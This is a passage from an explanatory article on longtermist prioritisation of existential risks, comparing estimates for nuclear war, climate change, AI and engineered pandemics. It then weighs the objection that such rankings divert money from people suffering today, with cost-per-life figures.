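People who judge threats by their long-run cost usually rank nuclear war and climate change well below AI and engineered pandemics. Ord's estimates of the existential risk from AI and engineered pandemics are 100 and about 33 times his estimate for nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley expect that a strongly longtermist government would move money from nuclear measures to AI and pandemic measures. They cite Ord's estimates of 5% for a full-scale nuclear war and 0.1% for a nuclear existential catastrophe, which imply that 1 such war in 50 would cause an existential catastrophe. For people alive now, though, a 5% chance of billions of deaths is among the largest risks.

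Others rank nuclear war higher because of its indirect effects, which could leave humanity less able to survive a later disaster or put worse governments in charge of the recovery. For nuclear war to match Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, however, about two-thirds of full-scale wars would have to destroy humanity's long-run potential, directly or indirectly. Someone who expects most societies to recover cannot accept that, but could still put the nuclear risk several times higher than Ord does.

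Shulman and Thornley accept that climate change could also add to extinction risk indirectly, by worsening conflicts between countries and pushing governments towards risky technical fixes. Ord guesses that total risk would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower without climate change. The top of that range is ten times his estimate of the direct risk, but less than a third of his figure for engineered pandemics, and Halstead's estimate of the indirect risk is far lower than Ord's. The stronger case for cutting emissions is the harm warming will do this century, which does not depend on any estimate of extinction risk. Kent adds that the small chance of a truly catastrophic change might cost more than the expected damage, and that governments should fund research on it.

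### People who are already suffering

Many critics of longtermism object that ranking threats by extinction risk draws attention and money away from people who are poor, hungry or ill today. Many present needs are unmet. Abraham and colleagues found that the least developed countries received $36 billion of climate investment in 2024, under 2% of the total, and that international public funding for them fell 24% in a year. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that pledges of public money to help developing countries tackle climate change fell by more than 70% in 2026.

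Concern about extinction does not seem to have caused these cuts. Abraham and colleagues blame tight budgets, competing demands and higher interest rates for the 2024 decline. Shulman and Thornley answer the wider objection by arguing that the measures they recommend would protect people alive today, including those in poor countries, who would be among the first to starve if trade in food stopped.

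The objection is stronger for a donor with a fixed sum to give. Counting everyone in the world, Shulman and Thornley's package would save 5 million lives in expectation for $400 billion, or $80,000 each. If it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, each life would cost $16,000. Both figures are well above the $3,500 that the best charities need to save a life, so a donor who counts only present lives should give to those charities unless a particular measure against catastrophe saves lives much more cheaply than the whole package.

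A government has less reason than a small donor to treat reducing extinction risk and funding life-saving charities as rivals. Spending $400 billion at $3,500 a life would mean saving 114 million people, nearly twice the number who die worldwide each year from all causes, so charities would run out of opportunities at that price long before they spent the money.
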